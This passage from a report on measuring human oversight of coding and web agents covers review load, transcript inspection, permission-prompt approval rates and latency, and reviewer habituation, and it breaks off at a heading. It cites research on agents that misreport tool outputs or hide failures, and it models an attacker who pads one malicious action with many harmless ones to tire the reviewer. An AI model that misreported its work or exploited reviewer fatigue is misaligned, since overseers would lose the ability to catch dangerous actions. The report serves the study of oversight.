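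Agents make these measures more important because they produce more code than the same reviewers can read at their old pace. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on a single company. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer using AI. By April 2026, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

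The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many pull requests on average. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines.

The company coped mainly by shifting review from people to software. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, so among pull requests that a person reviewed, the share without such a comment rose from roughly 56% to 69%. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, but approved about twice as many changes without comment.

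A reviewer who finds nothing wrong may have nothing to write, so an approval without comment isn't necessarily a rubber stamp. Viewing time would help identify careful reviews, but the pull-request history that He and colleagues analyzed contains only comments, decisions and timestamps. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge, after adjustment for author, month and size. They also drew about 9% more human comments. The researchers interpret this as greater reviewer engagement, which is plausible, but the 20% increase is in elapsed time and may be mostly waiting.

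The company's overall figures show that elapsed time can be misleading. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of all pull requests took at least 66 hours. This threshold then fell because fewer changes were reviewed thoroughly. Thorough reviews were still slower than before the surge. For pull requests with a written human comment, the threshold rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak near 114, and was still about 73 in 2026.

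Quality did not drop suddenly. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and pull request authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-authored code. These are crude measures that miss problems that develop slowly, and the company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, so results may differ elsewhere.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of significant lines in each change merged by a person rose by 105.9% in a year. The number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and agentic AI accounted for more than 80% of that increase. If the two increases cover the same kinds of change, each developer now produces about three times as many lines. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups have thousands waiting for review.

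Meta responded with RADAR, a system that approves low-risk changes automatically. It checks each change's type and origin, a machine-learned risk score and an AI reviewer's verdict. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed were undone at a third of the rate of others and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR selects changes because they look safe, so those ratios don't show that it reviews as well as a person would.

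Systems like this also distort average viewing time. Suppose half of all pull requests take a person one minute to review and the other half take nine, for an average of five. If software takes over the quick half, the average human viewing time rises to nine minutes, although nobody is reading more carefully. For some human-written changes, RADAR also lets the author merge first and have a colleague review later, so the company may have intended a viewing time of zero at the merge. Viewing time is informative only if the company compares similar changes and knows which ones a person was supposed to read.

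### Errors that software can correct

Generated code is the easiest problem to fix. Many changes include files that a program wrote and nobody expects people to read line by line, such as long lists of exact versions of outside packages. When He et al. added up changed lines, they had to cap extreme pull-request sizes so that a few changes with generated or copied-in files wouldn't dominate the totals.

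If 380 of the 400 lines in the earlier example came from such a file, the reviewer spent up to 90 seconds on 20 lines, or up to 4.5 seconds per line. That is at least 800 lines an hour, which is fast but plausible. Moved code needs similar treatment, because a diff may show a 200-line function moved to another file as 200 lines removed and 200 added. Software can match the two blocks and count only the lines that differ. It should still make the reviewer look at those lines, because a small edit is easy to miss inside a large move.

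Software can exclude most idle time by counting only while the tab is visible and focused, and by stopping the count after a set period without input. Some long pauses will remain ambiguous, since the reviewer could be reading or away, so the software can report viewing time under several cutoffs. If a review looks too short even with a five-minute cutoff, the choice of cutoff doesn't explain it.

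Time recorded on the web page misses review done in other tools. A careful reviewer may open the changed code in an editor, run it there and return to the page only to click the approval button. The page would then record a few seconds, even if the review was thorough. An editor extension could partly correct this by logging how long the reviewer had each pull request open and adding that time to the total, but it would miss anyone using an unsupported editor.

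At Facebook, Lämmel and colleagues faced a harder version of this problem, because engineers worked on several changes at once and used many loosely connected tools. Logs of database queries or documentation often didn't show which change an engineer was working on. Their system divided each day into ten-minute windows and estimated the most likely change for each, using clues such as change numbers in web addresses and similarities between edited files. In one sample, the clue that applied to the most windows was strong enough to pass the system's threshold in only about a quarter of them. Such estimates may be good enough to measure weekly workloads, but a ten-minute window is far too coarse to judge a 90-second review.

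### Errors that software cannot correct

Some reviewers read little of the code and rely on tests or an AI-written summary instead. Software can separately record how long they had the test results or summary open, but it can't determine whether relying on them was reasonable. Ten seconds with a correct summary and the right tests may be enough for a routine change. If neither the summary nor the tests cover refunds, a reviewer who spends the same ten seconds will miss a fault in how the billing function handles them, and the log will look the same for both reviews.

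A reviewer's prior knowledge of a change is even harder to measure. A developer who planned a change with an agent and watched it make the edits may need only a minute with the final diff, while a colleague seeing it for the first time may need half an hour. Software could use the person's earlier work on the same files as a rough guide, but it can't measure what they remember or understood. Meta's reviewer recommendation system may add to the problem. In the version that Rigby and colleagues tested in 2022, the most important factor in choosing a reviewer was how long that person had spent looking at the author's changes over the past 90 days. The system therefore tends to pick people who already know the author's work and may legitimately need less time to review it. A company could ask reviewers whether they knew a change beforehand, but those who had barely read it would have an incentive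 to say yes.

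## Inspection of an agent's actions and tool outputs during a run

An agent's transcript, the running record of its tool calls and their outputs, shows the commands it ran, the files it read and the errors it met, which a finished diff doesn't. Many people don't follow the transcript closely. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, where respondents could choose several answers, 40.2% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring, though 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop it when necessary. 30.8% said they review its changes step by step, and 26.2% said they watch which files it reads.

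### What an interface can record

Interfaces often collapse a long tool output to a single line that the person can click to see the rest. Software can log when the person clicks and how long the output stays open, along with several other actions.

| Event | What it implies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding a collapsed tool output | The person noticed the step and chose to see its result | Whether they read or understood it |
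| Opening a file the agent touched | They wanted more context than the transcript gave | Which lines they read, and files they opened in another program |
| Scrolling back through the transcript | They were looking for an earlier step | What they were looking for, which may only have been a command to copy |
| Rerunning a test | They wanted to see the result for themselves | Whether the test covers the likely fault |
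| Interrupting the agent | Someone was present and wanted it to stop | Why they stopped it, and any watching that led to no interruption |

The interface's design affects all of these counts. If it shows every output in full, nobody needs to expand one. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described an agent whose displayed reasoning disappeared once the final answer arrived, so a person who came back later could not scroll back to read it. Software also has to record whether the person or the agent caused a pause, because agents stop on their own to ask questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code does this more often than people interrupt it.

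A raw count of opened outputs is not very informative, because most outputs don't need a look. A better measure is similar to the coverage measure for required items:

Inspection rate = outputs opened in time to act on them / outputs that called for a look

Suppose the agent working on the billing function makes 40 tool calls: 30 file reads, six edits, three test runs and one permanent deletion. The developer opens the outputs of two test runs and of the deletion, which are 7.5% of all outputs but three of the four that arguably needed review. Opening the deletion's output shouldn't count as an inspection, however, because the output appeared only after the files were gone. To prevent a mistake, the developer would have had to inspect the command before it ran. The inspection rate for those four calls is therefore two out of four, or 50%.

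Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls on its public API were irreversible, so a supervisor could closely inspect every irreversible call and still ignore nearly everything else.

In the laboratory study by Dissanayake and colleagues, what people checked mattered more than how many checks they made. Participants did some extra checking in about 92% of the tasks with a hidden fault in the first round, and in 91% in the second, after seeing their first-round results. But the share of faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, mainly because they chose better checks and better understood what those checks showed. A log that recorded only whether someone had made an extra check would have shown no improvement.

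More activity does not mean closer inspection. Participants spent 62% of the task without typing when they fixed a hidden fault, compared with 43% when they missed it. Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish the two groups of tasks. Participants were probably reading or thinking when they weren't typing, although the keyboard log is not enough to confirm this. Opening one output and leaving it open for 40 seconds without typing is therefore better evidence of inspection than opening and closing five outputs in three seconds.

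### Opening an output and having it on screen

Opening a collapsed output is stronger evidence of a supervisor's attention than having an output displayed on screen. An output can appear just because the agent produced it, but to open a collapsed one, the supervisor has to notice it and want to know more.

Suppose attentive supervisors open the output of a failed command in 80% of runs and inattentive ones in 10%. An attentive supervisor is then eight times as likely to open it. If a one-line version of the output appears on screen for both groups in every run, its appearance doesn't help to tell them apart.

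Leaving the output closed is also evidence, though weaker. Attentive supervisors leave it closed in 20% of runs and inattentive ones in 90%, so an inattentive supervisor is 4.5 times as likely to do so. But suppose attentive supervisors leave it closed in 80% of runs because a test already covers the same risk. That is close to the 90% for inattentive supervisors, so an unopened output is then almost no evidence either way.

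A developer who has just seen the billing function pass a refund test has little reason to check its refund handling by opening the outputs of the agent's edits. But the test would not reveal that the agent had also deleted a folder. A pass is also weaker evidence if the agent wrote the test, because it may have misread the refund rule when writing both the function and the test.

People don't always check what a test covers. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study assumed the solution was correct because the supplied checks passed, although the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality. Another noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capitalization, tried it, and found the fault. The second participant had good reason to stop looking after running that test, but the passing checks alone did not justify stopping.

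An agent's summary is a weaker substitute for the original output than a test result is. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents misrepresented tool outputs or concealed failures in their reports. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that an agent is wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and said it sounds very confident even then. Reviewers can reasonably rely on a summary for low-risk steps, but they need the original output to check whether the agent reported it correctly.

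### Auto-approval and interruptions in Claude Code

In Anthropic's February 2026 study, people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of sessions with full auto-approval, meaning that they approved no actions by hand. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

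Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic sees the rise in interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring".

The recorded reasons for interrupting support this only in part. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions from the surrounding conversation and published the most common reasons:

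| Reason for interrupting | Share | Does it suggest that the person was checking the work? |
|---|---|---|
| To give missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Often, though they may just have remembered something they forgot to mention |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Not necessarily, since a delay is obvious without reading anything |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | They had probably read some of the output |
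| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | Unclear |
| To change the requirements | 5% | No, because the change is to the goal |

These categories cover 68% of interruptions. Even if every interruption in the first row came from someone checking the agent's work, and the mix of reasons was the same at all levels of experience, experienced users would have made such interruptions in about 2.9% of turns and new users in 1.6%. The published data don't break down the reasons by experience, so experienced users' additional interruptions might have come mostly from corrections or mostly from impatience.

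Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues took an unusually long run or conversation as a sign that the agent had lost track of the task. One found that redirecting an agent partway through didn't work, so they stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again. An interruption recorded as "slow" could therefore reflect experienced judgment or impatience. The person's next action, such as opening an output or rewriting the instructions, would help distinguish the two.

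The rise from 5% to 9% could also occur without any change in how closely people watch. If experienced users give the agent longer tasks, each turn leaves more time for an interruption. If the chance of interruption per minute is constant, doubling the length of a turn would raise the rate from 5% to 9.75%. Anthropic's post gives turn lengths by date, not by experience, so this remains possible. Comparing interruptions per hour of agent work would be fairer.

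The two groups may also contain different kinds of people. The figures cover users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared on February 18, 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time steered new users toward manual approval. Claude Code now starts in auto mode, so a high auto-approval rate may only mean that people kept the default setting.

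A high interruption rate is not necessarily good. Between August and December 2025, average interventions per session by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent improved rather than because they paid less attention.

Other evidence gives little reason to assume that experience with agents improves supervision. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, which had a small sample, people who often used agents were no better at fixing hidden faults than those who didn't. Skill in Python did seem to help, with success rates of 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31.8% of respondents said they pay less attention once an agent has performed reliably.

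Anthropic's data show that some experienced users are still present during runs, since they have to be there to interrupt, but they interrupt only about 9% of turns.

### Supervising an agent on web pages

An experiment with agents that operate websites comes closer to showing what supervisors notice. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied manipulative page designs, such as a box already ticked to share the user's data. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one such design. Twenty-two people did half of the tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's web agent, Operator, on the other half. They did not know that the study was about manipulation.

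The supervisors watched recordings of Operator, with its written plan in one panel and its actions in another. They could pause the recording, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping the rest of the task. Most switched between the two panels, though some relied only on the plan. They tended to step in when the agent did something unexpected, such as moving past the terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and otherwise accepted its choices.

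People avoided the tricks more often when supervising. The table in Tang and colleagues' paper shows higher avoidance in ten of the 16 tasks, no change in four and lower avoidance in two, although their text says supervision helped in 14. The simple average of the tasks' avoidance rates rises from 72% to 85%. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person changes a task's result by about nine percentage points.

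Supervising the agent helped people most on the tasks where it was most likely to ask for help. In an earlier part of the study, Operator working alone avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those five, people avoided the trick 33% of the time when working alone and 54% when supervising, so supervisors still fell for it almost half the time. On the other 11, people avoided the trick 90% of the time alone and 98% when supervising. The larger gain on those five tasks fits the researchers' observation that supervisors almost always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it.

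Supervisors also narrowed their attention to what the agent had chosen, which the researchers call attentional tunneling. Four participants said they had looked only at the product the agent selected, and so overlooked manipulative claims about other products. Two looked only at the tab it had opened. Another said of the agent's choice, "I did not even see other ones". Thirteen participants had to guess the agent's reasons for its actions, which left less attention for the page.

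The evidence for this narrowing comes mainly from interviews, since the study did not include eye tracking. Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of those they did alone. With about 176 answers in each condition, that gap could be due to chance. The recordings may also have exaggerated the effect, because viewers couldn't scroll or open another tab during playback. Participants also lost nothing by skipping a task, whereas someone who needed to buy the product might have let the agent continue.

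Still, attentional tunneling would be a serious problem for any measure based on opened outputs. Suppose the billing agent never opens the file that defines how the club handles refunds. The developer could open every output in the transcript, for an inspection rate of 100%, and never see that file. Software can count unopened outputs, but to detect that the agent skipped a file, it would also need a list of the files the agent should have consulted.

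### Eye-tracking with shopping assistants

*When Interfaces "Act for You"* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 72 participants used a chat assistant on a mock shopping site. In some tasks the assistant only recommended a product, coupon or shipping option, and participants clicked on it themselves. In others it acted for them, and they could undo or change what it did. Half the participants saw a short preview of each action with a reason for it, while the others saw only a brief statement.

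Tasks that took roughly three minutes were about 26 seconds shorter when the assistant acted. The odds that a participant would override one of its choices, for example by removing a product or changing the shipping, were about three times as high (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 6.9). Part of this increase may reflect how overrides are counted rather than closer supervision. A person who dislikes a recommendation can choose something else, but once the assistant has put a product in the cart, the person has to undo that choice. The paper also notes that an override can express a change of preference as well as distrust or the correction of an error. Interruptions of a coding agent are similarly ambiguous.

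The researchers also measured verification latency, the time from an assistant's action to the person's first fixation on the updated cart or controls. Previews and reasons shortened this latency by about a third of a second. They also drew more attention to the chat, but they did not reliably reduce overrides or make people look back and forth between the chat and the controls more often.

The shorter latency shows that people looked at the result sooner, perhaps because they knew from the preview what to expect. They may not have checked it any better, because latency is measured only up to the first fixation on the cart. The study did not vary the assistant's reliability, so it could not test whether people who looked sooner caught more mistakes. The purchases were also imaginary and easy to reverse. The questionnaire results need particular caution, because the paper reports an average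 of 5.176 for perceived transparency on a scale that ends at 5.

For coding agents, software could record a similar delay without an eye tracker by timing how long someone takes to open a tool output after it appears. A short delay would show only that the person responded quickly.

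## Approval rates and approval latency at permission prompts

A supervisor can ignore a tool output but has to answer a permission prompt, and the answers provide two measures. The approval rate is the share of prompts that people approve, and approval latency is the time between a prompt appearing and the decision. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking rejection rates and approval times to see whether human approval at a bank is more than a formality. The paper's draft scheme would class an agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest if the logs showed consistently reflexive approvals.

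### Why a 97% approval rate doesn't prove inattention

Early in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) was 97%. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

A high approval rate can also mean that nearly all the prompts were safe. The rate depends on three quantities: the share of prompts that are dangerous (r), the share of dangerous prompts that the person rejects (the catch rate, c), and the share of safe prompts that the person rejects (f).

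Approval rate = 1 − rc − (1 − r)f

The term rc is the share of all prompts that are dangerous and rejected, and (1 − r)f is the share that are safe and rejected. Suppose that 0.5% of prompts are dangerous and that nobody rejects a safe one. Out of 1,000 prompts, a perfect reviewer rejects the five dangerous ones and has an approval rate of 99.5%. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of dangerous prompts, as paid testers did in an Anthropic experiment, rejects fewer than one on average and has an approval rate of 99.93%. The two rates differ by less than half a percentage point, even though the second reviewer approves more than four-fifths of the dangerous prompts.

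Real users also reject safe prompts, for instance because they have changed their mind or would rather do the step themselves. This makes the approval rate even less informative. If 0.5% of prompts are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would match Anthropic's 97% approval rate by rejecting 2.5% of the safe prompts, and the poor reviewer would match it by rejecting 2.9%.

The approval rate sets an upper limit on the catch rate, the share of dangerous prompts that people reject. The catch rate cannot exceed the share of all prompts rejected divided by the share that are dangerous. If 10% of Claude Code's prompts were dangerous, people who reject 3% of prompts could be catching at most 30% of the dangerous ones. If 3% or fewer were dangerous, their catch rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Anthropic doesn't estimate the share of dangerous prompts, but it says that most prompts are probably for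 safe, routine commands.

The comparison with plans shows that users don't approve everything. It is weaker evidence that they neglect permission prompts, because a plan contains much more to disagree with. A developer may reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong library or does the steps in an awkward order, but has little reason to reject a request to run the tests.

The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. These settings mostly remove prompts that people would have approved, which should lower the approval rate for the remaining prompts, yet the rate rose. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may have made fewer requests that anyone would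 want to refuse. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either approval rate, so the method may also have changed.

Approval rates from different products are not comparable either. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) sorts agents by what triggers a prompt. Some ask before every action, while OpenAI's Codex can automatically approve operations inside a sandbox and ask only about those that would cross its boundary. A Codex user therefore sees fewer routine requests and will probably reject a larger share of prompts than a Claude Code user who is equally careful. Some tools also let people edit an action before approving it. If the log records an edited command as a plain approval, it omits one of the clearest signs that the user read the command.

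### Measuring the time to a decision

Software needs to record at least four timestamps to measure latency properly: when the prompt appeared, when its window was in focus, when the person first pressed a key or clicked, and when they decided. If a developer is away from the desk when an agent asks to run a long command, the time between the prompt and the decision includes the time they were away.

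| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| The prompt appears, with the command still loading | 0 s |
| The full command is on the screen | 4 s |
| The developer returns and the window gets focus | 95 s |
| First input: the developer scrolls through the command | 101 s |
| Decision: the developer approves | 107 s |

The raw latency is 107 seconds, but the developer was there for only the last 12 of them. A better measure starts the clock when the developer could first have read the whole request:

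Attended latency = time of decision − the later of (full command displayed, window in focus)

Here it is 107 − 95 = 12 seconds. The first input came halfway through, after six seconds of apparent reading, and the other six seconds were spent scrolling and deciding. If the window loses focus again before the decision, the software should record the time out of focus separately.

Many agents stream their text, displaying it as the model generates it. Measuring latency from the first word therefore counts loading time as reading time. Streaming can also make latency understate reading time. If the agent has just explained the command, the developer may have read everything before the prompt appears and approve it half a second later. A key press meant for something else may also land on a prompt that has just appeared, producing an even shorter latency even though the developer made no decision.

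Approval latency is also hard to interpret when prompts appear in a batch. Suppose three requests appear together and the developer approves them after 12, 13 and 14 seconds. If latency is measured from when the requests appeared, all three seem to have received plenty of attention. If it is measured from the previous decision, the second and third seem to have received only one second each. The timestamps don't show whether the developer read all three requests before answering any of them or read only the first, so software should report 14 seconds for the batch rather than a separate figure for each prompt.

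Absence from the desk has the largest effect on measured approval latency. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers. The median wait for the person's next message was 1.4 minutes, but the mean was 46.7 minutes, because one wait in a hundred lasted 13.9 hours or more. These waits are gaps between messages, not approvals, but a prompt left open overnight would distort mean approval latency in the same way, so medians and percentiles are much safer than means.

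### Published times for agent approvals

No published study appears to report how long people take to answer agents' permission prompts in everyday work. Zhu and colleagues come closest. For about 253,000 of Codex's tool calls, they subtracted the tool's running time from the total time between the call and its result. The remainder includes any wait for approval, plus the time needed to start the command and return its output.

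The median remainder was 0.13 seconds, and in 90% of calls it was no more than 0.24 seconds. Hardly anyone can read and approve a command that fast, so most of these calls evidently didn't wait for a person. The slowest 1% took ten seconds or more. The researchers suspect that approvals explain some of these long waits, but their data don't separate human approvals from automatic ones or from other delays.

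Experiments with simulated agents provide actual decision times. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a fictional day of emails, travel and purchases. The 34 participants who had to approve every action spent an average total of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds per prompt. The prompts described each action in plain language, without code.

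Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recorded much longer times in a study of requests that look harmless on their own. For example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows the user wanted to withhold.

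Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompt designs. The first gave only a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call, and the third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and briefly summed up their combined effect.

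| Prompt design | Median decision time | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | All requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 91.7% | 73.3% |
| Exact details | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 90.0% | 66.7% |
| Full log | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 87.5% | 60.0% |
| Linked summary | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 85.8% | 55.0% |

With half the requests unsafe, the overall approval rate changes with the catch rate, as the formula predicts. In everyday work, unsafe requests are presumably rare, so a change in the catch rate would barely affect the overall approval rate.

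In the table, latency also depends strongly on what the prompt displays. The median time was more than twice as long with the full log as with the short description, so a company that redesigned its prompts could see latency jump even if its staff were no more or less conscientious. People who saw the linked summary were faster and approved fewer unsafe requests than people who saw the full log, although the difference in unsafe approvals is uncertain (7.9 percentage points fewer after adjustment, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more).

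Neither experiment provides a normal latency for comparison, because participants had nothing else to do and nothing of their own at stake, whereas developers get permission prompts in the middle of other work.

### Alerts in hospitals and browsers

Hospitals have timed a similar decision on a much larger scale. Their electronic health record systems show doctors pop-up alerts that they must respond to before continuing. An alert might warn that a patient has no recorded weight for calculating doses, or that a contrast dye is dangerous for someone with poor kidney function.

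*Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) analyzed 1.2 million interruptive alerts from Duke University's hospitals and clinics between June 2015 and November 2016. The system recorded to a tenth of a second when each alert appeared and when the clinician closed it. The researchers discarded times over ten minutes, assuming the clinician had turned to something else.

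The median time to close an alert was 2.4 seconds for hospital inpatients and 3.6 seconds in outpatient clinics. Clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts in under three seconds and 26% in under two. Elias and colleagues think that clinicians closed many of the alerts in the under-two-second group out of habit, with little conscious thought. But they acknowledge that people may recognize a familiar alert and handle it properly in that time. A developer may likewise recognize a routine test command.

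Patient safety alerts stayed open for a median of 5.2 seconds, compared with 2.6 for other alerts. Clinicians may have taken the important alerts more seriously, but safety alerts were also rarer and more often required a typed reply or a changed order. Across all inpatient alerts, the median was 7.1 seconds when the clinician had to type or choose a reply and 2.2 when one click was enough. A timestamp for the first input would have helped separate reading time from typing time. The study also couldn't link time spent on an alert to better care.

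A clinician's next action after an alert can add information that timing alone doesn't provide. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked 616 non-interruptive alerts, which primary care doctors could open when they liked. Doctors went straight from the alert to the patient's record in 34% of cases. The rate was 55% for alerts that recommended a medication and 28% for those that only gave information. When doctors didn't go to the record, the alert stayed on display for a median of 15 seconds.

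With agents, a developer might similarly open a script in an editor before approving a request to run it. As with diffs, measurements that exclude time in other windows would miss the most careful part of the review.

*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites research in which clinicians ignored as many as 96% of alerts. That figure is close to Anthropic's 97%, and just as ambiguous without knowing how many of the alerts deserved a response.

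Like permission prompts, browser security warnings ask people to go ahead or turn back. Hossain and colleagues cite research showing that the effectiveness of these warnings depends strongly on their design, and Salerno and colleagues cite evidence that people pay less attention to security warnings they see repeatedly. The time people take to click through one browser's warning would therefore be a poor standard for another browser's warning, and a worse one for an agent's permission prompts.

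### Habituation and tiredness

Habituation means that people respond less and less to something that keeps recurring without consequences. The Duke data may include an example. During the study, some clinics introduced an alert for uncontrolled blood pressure that prompted the doctor to choose a reason or a planned response. Doctors spent a median of ten seconds on it in the first two months and six seconds from the third month on. They may have stopped thinking about the alert, or just learned where the options were.

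In Salerno and colleagues' survey of developers, 48% said they read permission requests carefully and 34% said they skim them. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows, but leave this for others to test.

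Data on pull requests cover a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in public projects, for a total of 11,429 reviews. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes halved to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest.

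Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a careful reviewer may approve code without commenting. In the same projects, approval of human-written pull requests fell over the period, which counts against the idea that reviewers simply became more lenient generally. But the agents' code may have improved, and the researchers did not measure its quality directly.

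Median latency in that study rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. It was measured from when the agent opened the pull request, so most of it was probably time spent waiting in a queue. A company that read longer latency as more careful review would have reached the opposite conclusion to the study's.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what would happen if reviewers tired as prompts accumulated. A guard program scores each action an agent proposes, lets those below a threshold run, and sends the rest to a person. The person's reliability, meaning the chance that they catch a dangerous action, depends on the number of prompts they have already reviewed (ℓ) and on how many they can handle before they begin to tire (C):

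Reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action at first, half of them after 50 prompts, and one in five from 65 prompts onwards.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions chosen to be difficult. When the guard sent all of them to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. The best result came from sending only 64% of the actions, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through. The guard allowed some dangerous actions itself, but the reviewer was fresher for those it sent. With a capacity of 50, sending 72% of the actions worked best, and the share of dangerous actions that got through fell from 39% to 22%.

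An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a cautious guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, so 50 harmless actions produced 44 prompts, enough to give the malicious action a 40% chance of approval. With a guard that sent only 26%, the reviewer did not tire until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

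No human reviewers took part in this simulation. It assumes the decline, so it isn't evidence that people tire in this way or at this speed. If the decline were gentle enough, sending everything to the reviewer would be best. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers after a break, and two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, far more than a developer would normally see. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the catch rate did fall as prompts accumulated, but the testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the start.

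The formula also doesn't distinguish tiredness from habituation. A break should help a tired reviewer, while a habituated one may need prompts that look different or appear less often. Logs could help tell them apart. Tiredness is the more likely cause if latency recovers after lunch, and habituation is more likely if it recovers only when an unfamiliar kind of request appears.

### Fewer prompts, and different ones

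Claude Code users see fewer permission prompts since August 14, 2026, when auto mode, which uses an automated check, became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would also make auto mode the default. Users can still choose manual approval, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

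In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit those within the project without approval. When auto mode's check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual prompts. Many of the prompts people still see therefore come from sessions in which the check has already blocked an action.

This selection changes the approval rate even if reviewers behave exactly as before. In early tests, Anthropic's check missed 17% of a small set of real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. At those rates, if 50 of 10,000 actions were dangerous and every blocked action went to a person, that person would see about 40 dangerous actions and 40 safe ones. About half the prompts would be for dangerous actions, instead of one in 200. The perfect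 reviewer's approval rate would drop from 99.5% to about 50%, and that of the reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions would drop from 99.93% to about 93%.

Yan's experiment shows a similar effect with real people. A second group of 44 participants supervised the same 18 actions, but a model had already approved eight of them. The remaining ten included all seven actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance. This group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with eight in the group that reviewed all 18 actions, and its approval rate works out to about 59%, compared with 73%.

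The second group looks more careful on both measures, but it blocked only 54% of the seven unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the first group. That gap could be chance, so the safest reading is that the groups were about equally careful and saw different prompts. A company that switches to automated approval is likely to see the same shift in its own figures. It can compare reviewers before and after the switch only on the kinds of request that still reach them.

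## Planted errors as a test of whether reviewers read

Viewing time and approval latency measure how long someone had a request or diff in front of them, but neither shows whether that person would have stopped a dangerous one. A company can test this by planting a request or fault that a careful reader would reject, blocking any real effect, and recording the decision. Researchers can then use the catch rate as an outcome to compare with the other measures, as driving studies compare crashes with glance behavior.

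Ordinary requests usually contain no problem to notice, so they rarely reveal when someone approves without checking. Someone who approves a request with a planted error either didn't notice the error or didn't act on it.

### How to plant an error

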